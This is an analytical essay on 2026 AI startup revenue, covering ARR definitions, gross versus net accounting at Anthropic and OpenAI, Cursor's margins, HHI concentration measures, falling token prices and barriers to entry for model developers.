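On any of these readings, many people try Suno briefly and lose interest. This makes its ARR less reliable, because someone who pays $12.50 for a single month to make a wedding song adds $150 to ARR while subscribed. More than 100 million people have already tried Suno. It can keep its revenue steady by replacing customers who leave, but that gets harder once most people who are curious about AI music have tried it.

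Lovable could have a similar problem, because the yoga teacher may not need a second website. Visits to Lovable's site fell by about 40% between June and September 2025, according to Barclays analysts. But its ARR doubled between July and November, so most of the visitors it lost had probably never paid. Lovable can also keep customers by hosting the sites they build, since a working booking page gives the teacher a reason to keep paying.

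Doctors seem to use OpenEvidence habitually. They held about 20 million consultations with it in January 2026, up from 8.5 million the previous July. That is about 26 for each of the 757,000 doctors signed up, or more than one every working day. But advertisers such as drug companies pay for the service, not doctors. A drug company can cancel its ads because a patent has expired or a cheaper competitor has arrived, even if doctors like the service. OpenEvidence hasn't published how many advertisers renew.

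Harvey's customers are even harder to judge from revenue alone, because law firms usually buy software on contracts of a year or more. A firm whose lawyers stopped using Harvey in March could still count towards Harvey's ARR in November.

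## How much of this revenue do the companies keep?

Annualized revenue measures what customers pay a company, not what it keeps. Anthropic and OpenAI owe part of their sales to partners, and many of the other 32 companies pay a large part of theirs to Anthropic and OpenAI. Correcting for either kind of payment lowers the two leaders' combined share of sales only from 89% to about 88%. They have a larger share, perhaps 94%, of the money left after application companies pay for models.

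### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe their partners

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms. A bank that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, and Amazon takes a fee. About $2.16 billion, or 47%, of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through the two companies, up from 11% in 2023. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Reuters found these figures in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus and calculated the fees at about $351 million. That is about 16 cents per dollar sold through these platforms, or just under 8 cents per dollar of Anthropic's total revenue.

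The share of Anthropic's revenue that came from cloud marketplaces barely changed in 2026. It was 48% in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on the public version of the prospectus.

OpenAI's main revenue-sharing obligation is to Microsoft. MediaPost reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue until recently and will keep sharing revenue through 2030, with total payments potentially capped at $38 billion. It's unclear whether the rate is still 20%, so the calculation below uses 20% as the upper limit.

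In May, OpenAI had roughly $30 billion in annualized revenue and Anthropic roughly $40 billion. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $6 billion a year at a 20% revenue share, and Anthropic owed cloud providers about $3.1 billion if the 2025 fees still applied. Subtracting these payments from the two companies' combined $71.2 billion leaves $62.1 billion, or 87.6% of the $70.9 billion that remains for all the startups after the same subtraction.

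The split between Anthropic and OpenAI is an estimate, but a different split would barely change their combined share. Even if both had owed 20% of everything they sold, their remaining revenue would still have been about 87% of the total, more than six times that of the other 32 companies combined.

The $38 billion cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft made no difference in May. Paying $6 billion a year, OpenAI would take more than six years to reach it. At OpenAI's November revenue run rate of about $50 billion, it would take a little under four years, so the cap could save the company some money before the agreement ends.

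### Why OpenAI's revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

Mills explains that Anthropic counts the full price of a sale made through a cloud platform as revenue and the platform's fee as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. On a $100 sale with a 16% fee, a company would report $100 in revenue under Anthropic's method and $84 under OpenAI's, but it would keep $84 either way.

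US accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the "principal" in these sales because it sets the price and provides the service.

The difference between gross and net revenue also explains most of the $20 billion correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue in October 2026. OpenAI had given investors a higher figure to allow comparison with Anthropic's. That figure included partners' gross revenue, while the later one was net, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI hadn't lost any sales, but the Nasdaq fell 1.25% on the day the lower figure came out.

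A 16% fee can't explain a $20 billion gap, because partners would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's products a year for the fees to add up to that much. Most of the gap must come from sales that bring OpenAI very little. The most likely source is Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. The Information reports that Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of that revenue but no longer has to. If the $70 billion includes those sales, it includes a lot of money OpenAI never receives.

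The choice of accounting method affects Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share much less than you might expect from the $20 billion. Recording Anthropic's cloud sales net, as OpenAI does, would lower that share in May from 89% to 88.6%. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40%, the gap between its two September figures, would raise the share to about 90%. It would also put OpenAI at about $42 billion in May, slightly ahead of Anthropic, so the method could determine which of the two ranks first.

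### Money the ranking counts twice

The effect of double counting depends on how much the other 32 startups pay Anthropic and OpenAI for models. Nobody has published the total, so we have to assume a figure.

If the other 32 startups passed half of their $8.8 billion in revenue on to Anthropic and OpenAI, $4.4 billion of the group's $80 billion would be counted twice, so customers outside the group would be spending $75.6 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI would receive $66.8 billion of that directly, or 88%. Including the $4.4 billion that comes through the other startups, they would receive $71.2 billion, or 94%.

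| Part of their revenue the other 32 pass on | What outside customers spend | Leaders' share of direct sales | Leaders' share after model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80.0 billion | 89% | 89% |
| A quarter | $77.8 billion | 89% | 92% |
| Half | $75.6 billion | 88% | 94% |
| Three quarters | $73.4 billion | 88% | 97% |

The share of direct sales hardly changes, because even three quarters of the other 32's revenue is small compared with $71.2 billion. The last column changes much more. If the other 32 spend half their revenue on models, they attract almost 12% of customers' spending but keep only about 6%.

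Half is probably a high estimate of the share of revenue that the group passed on to Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor, with about $2.7 billion in revenue, may well have passed on more than half. But if it passed on three quarters, the remaining companies would still have had to pass on almost 40% of their revenue for the group to average half. ElevenLabs, Suno and Midjourney mainly run their own models, so they presumably pay Anthropic and OpenAI much less.

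If we also subtract the leaders' payments to partners, the leaders would keep $62.1 billion and the other 32 companies would keep $4.4 billion. The leaders would still have most of the total, at 93%.

### Gross margins at Cursor and other companies

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Cursor's was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information. For every $100 customers paid, Cursor spent $123 to serve them, before paying for research, offices or most of its staff. The margin had only recently turned positive by spring.

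In June, Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* still estimated Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20%. This may be an older figure, since it is close to January's. Either way, Cursor was keeping very little of its revenue around the time of the ranking.

Margins differ widely between customers. The newsletter Newcomer traces the worst losses to individual programmers who use their subscriptions very heavily. A programmer on a flat $20 plan who uses $60 worth of Claude in a month costs Cursor $40, most of which goes to Anthropic. Companies pay partly per employee and partly by use, so Cursor earns more when they use it heavily. By spring, Cursor had a positive gross margin on sales to companies but still lost money on individual accounts, according to devtake, citing a TechCrunch report.

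OpenAI also expected more than $1 billion in annualized revenue from its partnership with Cursor before it moved to cut Cursor off in August, according to news summaries on the jobs site Simplify. Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, responded that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

Both statements could be true. An OpenAI executive pointed out that the amount of text a model processes doesn't measure revenue. Cursor probably handled much of its traffic with its own cheap models, such as the one that completes lines of code, and sent harder work to other companies' expensive models. If OpenAI's estimate was right, Cursor would have spent more than a third of its $2.7 billion in revenue on OpenAI's models alone, and it was also paying Anthropic.

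Cognition and Perplexity don't publish their gross margins, so we can't tell how typical Cursor is. Published margins wouldn't always be comparable, because some startups, including Cursor, book part of their model costs as marketing, according to The Information. Suppose a startup earns $100 and spends $90 on models, $30 of it for people using a free version. Its gross margin is 10% if it counts the whole $90 as the cost of its product and 40% if it counts the $30 as marketing, though it has the same amount of money left either way.

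Anthropic's gross margin benefits from a similar choice, because the company books the cloud platforms' fees under sales and marketing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of about 85%. If Anthropic still paid the platforms at the 2025 rate, their fees came to about $1.2 billion, and counting them as a direct cost would lower the margin to about 78%.

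Even at 78%, Anthropic keeps far more of each dollar than Cursor does at this stage, but much of it goes into computing for research and future models, which cost another $9.7 billion in the same six months. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. The 94% in the table is therefore the money that reaches the two leaders, before they pay much of it to cloud companies.

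Some of the money that startups pay model providers comes from investors. The investment firm Coatue helped lead both Cursor's $2.3 billion funding round in November 2025 and Anthropic's $30 billion round three months later. *AI交易裂缝扩大* describes a loop in which Coatue's money goes to Cursor, Cursor spends it on Claude, and the resulting revenue supports the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic.

Some investor money does pass through Cursor to Anthropic, but the amount was small compared with Anthropic's business. Cursor's annualized revenue was between $1 billion and $2 billion in the quarter when its margin was minus 23%. If revenue was $1.5 billion, investors were covering a loss of about $345 million a year. Even if all of that went to Anthropic, it was less than 4% of Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025.

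### Run rates and revenue in the accounts

OpenAI started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion. Anthropic's run rate was almost twice its revenue for the year. Gaps this large are normal for companies growing this quickly.

| Company and period | Run rate | Revenue for the period | Revenue as a yearly rate |
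|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion (start of 2026) | $13.1 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9 billion (end of year) | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Almost $50 billion (September) | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Above $65 billion (July) | $17 billion | $68 billion |

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports the revenue figure that OpenAI gave investors. That figure fits the corrected run rate well. OpenAI also told investors that its run rate grew by 77% during the quarter, which means it was about $28 billion in June. Steady growth to $50 billion in September would have produced about $10.4 billion in revenue over the three months.

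The $70 billion run rate doesn't fit OpenAI's quarterly revenue. At that rate, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. Those two months would have had to average less than June, even though OpenAI was growing fast that quarter. The run rate and the quarterly revenue therefore weren't measuring the same thing.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to an updated prospectus reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In this case the run rate was a good guide to revenue, but growth had slowed. If the run rate was $65 billion in July, it averaged about $70 billion in August and September. Quarterly revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, based on figures in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn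 of revenue* (2026). Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Payment data point to a similar slowdown. Ramp, which issues company cards and tracks spending at more than 70,000 US businesses, found that their spending on AI models barely grew in August and September. The businesses were using the models more, but prices were falling. One index of what Anthropic's customers actually pay dropped by about half from mid-September. Under usage-based pricing, a price cut reduces revenue unless customers use a lot more, and a run rate calculated before the cut doesn't reflect that.

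Using run rates also slightly raises the two leaders' share in the May ranking, because they were growing faster than the other 32 companies. Assuming steady growth over the preceding six months, we estimate that annualized revenue averaged about $49 billion for the leaders and about $7.2 billion for the others. The leaders therefore made about 87% of the sales in those six months, compared with 89% of the run rate at the end.

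### How companies stretch ARR

No accounting rule defines ARR, so a company has a lot of freedom in what it includes. Suppose a startup signs a customer to a $120,000 yearly contract with six free months and the right to cancel after three. It could add $120,000 to its ARR that day, even though the customer might leave without paying anything. It could also count a paid trial as if it were certain to continue, or multiply its best month's revenue by twelve.

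It isn't known how many of the other 32 companies do any of this. A more common problem is calling revenue recurring when customers haven't promised to keep paying. Perplexity's annual recurring revenue (ARR), for example, includes spending on extra credits for its agent. Mills originally described OpenAI's $70 billion as ARR, although it included partners' sales.

Anthropic's ARR can vary widely with the definition used. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, Kahn reports, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. A strict ARR would include subscriptions and any committed minimum spending but leave out most of the rest. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter alone.

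If the other 32 startups had inflated their figures, Anthropic and OpenAI's share would be higher than 89%. For example, it would be 91% if the 32 startups' true revenue was a fifth lower than The Information reported, or about $7 billion. The only figure from company accounts for any of the 32 is reassuring, though. SpaceX's accounts show Cursor earning revenue at a yearly rate of about $4.6 billion in August and September, which is higher than any run rate reported for it in June.

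### Anthropic's largest customers

Two customers, unnamed in the prospectus, each supplied about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Together they paid about $1.1 billion, nearly a quarter of the total. Several of Anthropic's large customers had no long-term contract and could stop buying at any time, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026).

Cursor may have been one of the two customers, but this is a guess. A customer that accounted for 12% of sales paid about $550 million over the year. Cursor passed $1 billion in annualized revenue only in November, so its 2025 revenue was well below that. A $550 million bill would have taken most or all of it, which is possible for a company with a negative gross margin.

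By May 2026, a quarter of Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year, more than the other 32 companies earned together. Two of those companies could therefore no longer have accounted for that share. If two customers still did, at least one must have been a far larger company from outside the group.

Anthropic still relies heavily on a small number of buyers. Its top 1% of customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, according to an estimate from the data firm YipitData cited by 许. The figure is 80% for business spending on Anthropic and OpenAI together in Ramp's data, which cover only companies that use Ramp's services.

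Losing a few of these customers would hurt Anthropic because it has already committed to so much spending. The Associated Press reports that it has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within twelve months. That $70 billion is about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

The other 32 startups have limited power over Anthropic and OpenAI. If they paid half their May revenue to the two companies, they supplied about 6% of what the two earned. OpenAI expected $1 billion or more from Cursor, which was between 3% and 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time, and was prepared to give it up.

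## Does the 11% share show that the AI market is concentrated?

The 11% share shows that revenue among leading AI startups is concentrated, but those startups don't form a single market. Businesses' spending on access to AI models is closer to a single market, and by one estimate Anthropic and OpenAI have 86% of it. Even a share that large doesn't prove that the companies can raise prices or shut out competitors. So far prices have fallen steeply, though few companies can afford to enter.

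### Which products belong to the same market

A market consists of products that customers can use in place of each other. ElevenLabs and Cognition both appear in the ranking, but a shop that needs a voice for its phone line can't use Cognition's coding agent, Devin, instead. Devin competes with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, which do much the same job. ElevenLabs has less than 1% of the ranking's revenue but could still have a large share of spending on computer-generated voices.

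US competition authorities define a market with a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test. According to the Department of Justice, they consider whether the only seller of a group of products would probably worsen its terms by a small but significant amount, usually by raising a price. Suppose one company sold all AI voices and raised its prices by 5%. AI voices would be a market of their own if most video makers paid the extra, but the market would have to include human actors too if so many video makers hired them instead that the company lost money on the increase.

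The same test applies to AI and ordinary software. AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra accounted for 8% of spending in data from Zip, which makes corporate purchasing software, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*. If everything else in those budgets competed with AI, 89% of the AI spending would be only about 7% of the market.

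That market is probably too broad. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, 55% of AI spending is new money and the rest comes from existing software or labour budgets, so AI sometimes replaces other purchases but usually doesn't. Zip's 8% also combines all AI providers among one company's customers, so it can't show how concentrated AI spending is.

Market power, the ability to raise prices or shut out competitors, depends on more than market share. A company with 30% of sales may have more market power than one with 90% if its customers can't leave and the larger company's customers can switch in an afternoon.

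### The HHI of the 34 companies

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with five equal sellers scores 2,000. The US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* classifies any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

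If the 34 companies made up the whole market, Anthropic's share of about 50% would contribute 2,500 points and OpenAI's 39% about 1,520. The other 32 would add about 14 points, most of them from Cursor. The total is about 4,000, which is more than twice the threshold and about what a market with two and a half equal sellers would have. The split between Anthropic and OpenAI is a rough estimate, but the total would be almost the same if they had equal shares.

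In June 2025, when OpenAI had two thirds of the revenue and Anthropic a fifth, the index was about 4,850. It has since fallen because the two companies are now similar in size, even though their combined share rose from 87% to 89%.

The guidelines use the HHI to judge mergers, so a high score doesn't mean anyone has broken the law. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the merging companies' shares. If Anthropic had bought a company with 1% of the ranking's revenue, or $800 million, the index would have risen by exactly 100 points. In May, Cursor was probably the only one of the other 32 companies with more revenue than that.

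SpaceX's purchase of Cursor would have raised the HHI by only about 4 points, assuming xAI had 0.6% of the revenue. Yet the purchase led OpenAI to plan to stop supplying Cursor. The HHI doesn't capture that effect because it measures how much merging companies overlap as competitors, not their dealings with suppliers.

### How the result changes with who is counted

Microsoft, one of the public companies The Information left out, had earned at least $6 billion from its Copilot apps, MediaPost reports. Adding that amount lowers Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share from 89% to 83%, although the comparison is inexact because the $6 billion is actual revenue and the other figures are annualized. The addition doesn't count any model fees twice, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in Copilot for free.

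Including Chinese developers would lower the share further. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the October report that Epoch AI lists. At that ratio, their AI revenue would have been about $7 billion in May.

| Companies counted | Combined revenue | Two leaders' share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 34 startups | $80 billion | 89% | About 4,000 |
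| The 34 startups and Copilot | $86 billion | 83% | About 3,500 |
| The 34 startups, Copilot and six Chinese firms | $93 billion | 76% | About 3,000 |

Some products inside large Chinese companies bring in as much revenue as startups in the ranking. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), an essay on the structure of the AI industry, reports that Kling, a video generator from the public company Kuaishou, took in more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Kling would take in about $360 million a year, roughly twice the average for the 28 smaller companies in the group.

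Google is the most important omission, and its AI revenue is the hardest to add. It sells Gemini models, but it also puts AI into office software that companies already pay for and into its ad-funded search engine. Outsiders can't tell how much office subscription revenue comes from AI, and AI may earn Google the most money by keeping people on its search page.

Even so, the index in the table's last row would stay above 1,800 whatever Google's AI revenue was. It would be lowest, at about 2,300, if that revenue were $28 billion. With more than that, Google's own share would push the index back up.

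About a dozen business software firms, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, are together on track to earn billions of dollars a year from AI features, MediaPost reports. Adding many small sellers like these would lower the concentration index more than adding one large competitor would. But these firms buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so including their sales counts some revenue twice.

The two leaders' share is much smaller when measured against the broadest totals. They had a little under half of Exponential View's $175 billion estimate for the whole generative AI industry in June. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that the highest published total for business AI was about 40 times the lowest. The highest was Gartner's $1.478 trillion, which includes chips, servers and phones. The two leaders' $71 billion is less than 5% of that, but products like phones don't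 compete with Claude subscriptions.

### Shares in narrower markets

Access to models through an application programming interface (API) is a more plausible market than all AI startups, because a company whose software sends requests to Claude can send many of them to GPT or Gemini instead. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has 55% of business spending on APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

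These shares give an HHI of at least 4,100, up from about 2,800. Revenue in this market became much more concentrated over the year, mainly because Anthropic gained 15 points while Google lost 12. Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits if Anthropic looks strong, so its figures call for some caution. But the true HHI would be below 1,800 only if Menlo's figure for Anthropic were far too high, since shares of 30% each for Anthropic and OpenAI would be enough to reach 1,800.

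Chatbots for the general public have moved in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026, while Gemini's rose from 8.9% to 27.3% and Claude's from 1.6% to 8.9%, according to 防冷涂的腊. The HHI for visits fell from about 5,900 to 3,600. Visits aren't revenue, though, and most people use the free versions. Google was gaining visits from the public at about the time it was losing ground with software developers.

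The leading sellers of AI applications differ by type of work. Menlo estimates that $34 billion is spent on AI coding tools, with $24 billion of that, or about 71%, going to the AI labs' own products. Companies built around AI have 96% of the coding market, but established software firms receive 91% of AI spending in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources. The Information's count therefore covers coding well but leaves out most of what businesses spend on AI for IT.

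The venture capital firm a16z says Microsoft leads in business AI applications overall. A startup that sells an AI assistant for office work may worry more about Microsoft's Copilot than about Claude.

### Payment records from US businesses

Ramp, a company card firm, uses its customers' card and bill payments to produce an index of how many US businesses pay each AI developer (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI business, while 56.8% paid for AI of any kind (Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

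The shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both. That is about half of those that pay for AI. A business with accounts at two developers can move work between them more easily than one that has to find a new supplier, so these figures are a sign of competition.

Ramp's index has several weaknesses as a measure of market share. A business that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $1 million. Ramp's customers are all in the US, and they may use AI more than the average business. The index also misses products that are free or bundled with other products. Only 4.5% of the businesses paid Google for AI in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, though Gemini had more than a quarter of chatbot visits a few months later.

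Long-term trends in the index are also less reliable than they look. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic's share at 34.4% in April, when it first passed OpenAI. Later figures show a share of 41% in May. Ramp has changed its methods to track AI suppliers better, which probably explains part of the increase.

The companies rank in a different order in VentureBeat's August survey, which asked businesses what platform they mainly use to build and run AI agents. Among the 162 businesses that named one, OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11% (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The sample is small, but it shows that a business can spend a lot on Claude and still run its agents on another company's platform.

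### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Anthropic and OpenAI buy from markets at least as concentrated as their own. The OECD's July 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* compares competition at each stage from chips to finished applications. The table combines its findings with the UK competition authority's figures on cloud switching, which 防冷涂的腊 cites.

| Stage | Who sells | Prices | Switching |
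|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023 | Not given | Hard, because customers' software depends on Nvidia's |
| Cloud | Three firms had 74% in 2023 | Not given | Fewer than 1% of UK customers a year change their main provider |
| Models | 47 developers of language models, 8 of them at the frontier | Down nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026 | Fairly easy for single requests |
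| Applications | Varies by product | Not given | Harder once a product holds a customer's data and routines |

Nvidia's share alone gives chips an HHI of at least 8,100, twice the figure for the 34 startups. The HHI for cloud is at least 1,825, its value if the three largest firms have equal shares. The Nvidia and cloud shares are both three years old, and Nvidia's excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

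Competition looks much stronger among models. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Most of these companies have little effect on prices, so the OECD also looks at the frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight. A model typically stays there for only a few months before another performs better at the same price or equally well at a lower one.

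The OECD still calls this market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it. The eight developers on the frontier may have very different sales. A model can be the best value for a simple task and bring in hardly any revenue, because simple tasks are cheap. The number of developers on the frontier can therefore grow while API spending becomes more concentrated.

Applications have the lowest entry costs of the four, since a startup can rent a model. Their main risks come from distribution. A company that already supplies a customer's office software or phone can make its own AI the default or include it at no extra charge, and a startup can't match that with a slightly better product.

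### Are falling prices a sign of competition?

OpenAI had more than three times Anthropic's revenue in June 2025 and less revenue than Anthropic a year later. A leader that can be overtaken that quickly doesn't have a secure hold on its customers. But Anthropic was already the second-largest startup in the group and had raised billions of dollars, so its rise doesn't show that a new company could also overtake the leader.

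Prices have fallen quickly too. The OECD's index, which compares what customers pay for equally good models, fell by nearly 80% in 27 months, or roughly half every year. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), US businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in March 2026 and 68 cents in September. Kharazian reports a further 21% fall over one month in the autumn.

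Part of the decline in Ramp's data comes from customers choosing cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Fortune (2026) interprets the data as a sign that tokens are becoming more like a commodity, a product that customers buy on price because sellers offer much the same thing.

Prices can fall even without competition, because better chips and software make models cheaper to run and even a monopolist would usually pass on some of the savings. Anthropic's gross margin of roughly 80% also leaves room for further cuts, though much of the gross profit goes to developing models.

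The timing of one price cut is more informative. 许 reports that in late July, OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80%, within three days of the Chinese company Moonshot releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model. The timing doesn't prove that Kimi caused the cut, but competition from a model that anyone can download is a plausible reason for such a large cut.

Open-weight models have taken few customers from Anthropic and OpenAI so far. In June, 5.8% of US businesses that paid for AI used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Of those businesses, 96.4% also paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp uses these platforms as a stand-in for open-weight models. The true number of open-weight users could be lower, because the platforms also sell closed models, or higher, because the data leave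 out businesses that run downloaded models on their own computers.

Revenue also understates how much people use open-weight models, because they cost little. Menlo estimates that these models have 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but 4% of spending. If both percentages cover the same customers, a unit of use costs about a sixth as much on an open-weight model as on a closed one. If a company moves half its work to an open-weight model, the change might barely show up in a revenue ranking, except as lower sales for Anthropic or OpenAI.

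Anthropic's Fable 5 gives some direct evidence on pricing power. It was the most capable model on the market when it came out and cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After a month, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concludes that Fable's price had reached the limit of what businesses will pay.

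That conclusion is too strong for one month's data from a sample that leans towards tech firms. Many customers who turned down Fable may have chosen one of Anthropic's cheaper models instead of leaving, and a company that keeps such customers still has some power over what they pay. A better test would be whether customers moved to OpenAI or Google after Anthropic raised the price of a model they already used.

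The OECD points out that the cost of using AI can rise even as the price per token falls, because an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If a token costs half as much but a task takes ten times as many, the task costs five times as much.

### What keeps new model developers out

The cost of computing is the clearest barrier. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, more than the other 32 companies' combined annualized revenue in May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together were spending over $30 billion a year more than they took in, mostly because of training. A new developer would have to cover similar losses before it had many customers.

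Investors have given most of their money to the companies already ahead. The 50 private companies on Forbes's April 2026 AI 50 list had raised $305.6 billion, and about 80% of it, $242.6 billion, went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MarketScale's *AI startups collectively raised $305.6 billion*. The other 48 had raised an average of about $1.3 billion each since their founding, less than Anthropic spent on research computing every month.

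Funding doesn't measure market share. Forbes's editors chose the 50 companies, and the funding totals leave out what Google and Microsoft spend on AI from their own profits. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI investment is concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals, so the pattern extends beyond Forbes's list.

Large tech companies can get past this barrier. The five largest in the US spent $400 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD. SpaceX is the best recent example of entry into model development. The share of Ramp's business customers that pay SpaceX's AI arm rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, though some of the increase may come from Cursor's customers, if Ramp now counts them under SpaceX. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes down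 Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. But SpaceX had its own chip cluster and could pay $60 billion for Cursor, so its progress is weak evidence that an ordinary startup could do the same.

Distribution is another barrier, and even Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for nearly half its sales. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it directly, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). A new developer without such partners would have to win each business customer itself. An earlier OECD report on AI infrastructure warns that exclusive agreements can keep competitors from getting computing power or reaching customers, and suggests that authorities may need to intervene.

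Model developers can also favour some customers over others. Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD gives this as an example of how early partnerships can create "an undue competitive advantage". If a software company gets a more capable model months before its competitors do, it can find and fix flaws that they don't yet know about. Limiting access may still be the safer choice if the same model would help attackers.

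Switching could also become harder as businesses rely more on agents. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argues that a business becomes tied to one model as it builds routines, skills and agents around it. Cognition's experience supports this, since it had to rebuild Devin when a new Claude model behaved differently, even though it had not changed suppliers. About half of the businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI still pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, but opening an account with a second developer costs much less than building a second version of every agent.

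## Will application companies or model developers keep the value?

Model developers took a growing share of spending on AI in 2026, largely because they also sell applications. Independent application companies grew quickly too, and open-weight models gave them a cheaper alternative to paying for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But even customers who use open-weight models heavily spend most of their model budget on closed ones.

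Applications could become the most profitable part of AI and still leave little for the other 32 companies, because model developers sell applications too. Anthropic, for example, keeps the money Claude Code earns. People who argue about where the value will go often confuse applications with application companies.

### The case for model developers

Most application companies rent at least some of their models, so a model developer earns money when they succeed. The developer can also see from its own billing which customers are growing. If law firms pay a startup a lot to check contracts, the developer can build a contract checker too, and it gets the model at cost.

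Suppose the startup charges $100 a month per lawyer and pays the model's developer $40 of that. At a gross margin of 80%, roughly Anthropic's, the developer spends $8 running the model and keeps $32. If the developer sold its own contract checker for $60, it would keep $52 before paying for sales and support. The startup could match that price, but would have only $20 left after paying for the model.

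The developer gains from taking a customer from the startup only if sales and support for that customer cost it less than $20 a month. Law firms expect training, help with their own systems and someone to call when an answer is wrong, and these services could easily cost more than that. A developer may therefore do better by supplying startups in some fields and competing with them in others.

Model developers have good reasons to build applications themselves. Rike and Buchanan (2026) write in *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* that Chinese companies sell models close to the best American ones at 10–20% of the price, and that business customers are harder to lose once they rely on a finished application. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more money to spend on new products than most AI startups. Bishop (2026) reports in *Madrona’s annual IA40 list shows an AI industry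 splitting in two* that they and the data company Databricks had 92% of the $410 billion raised by 45 leading private AI companies.

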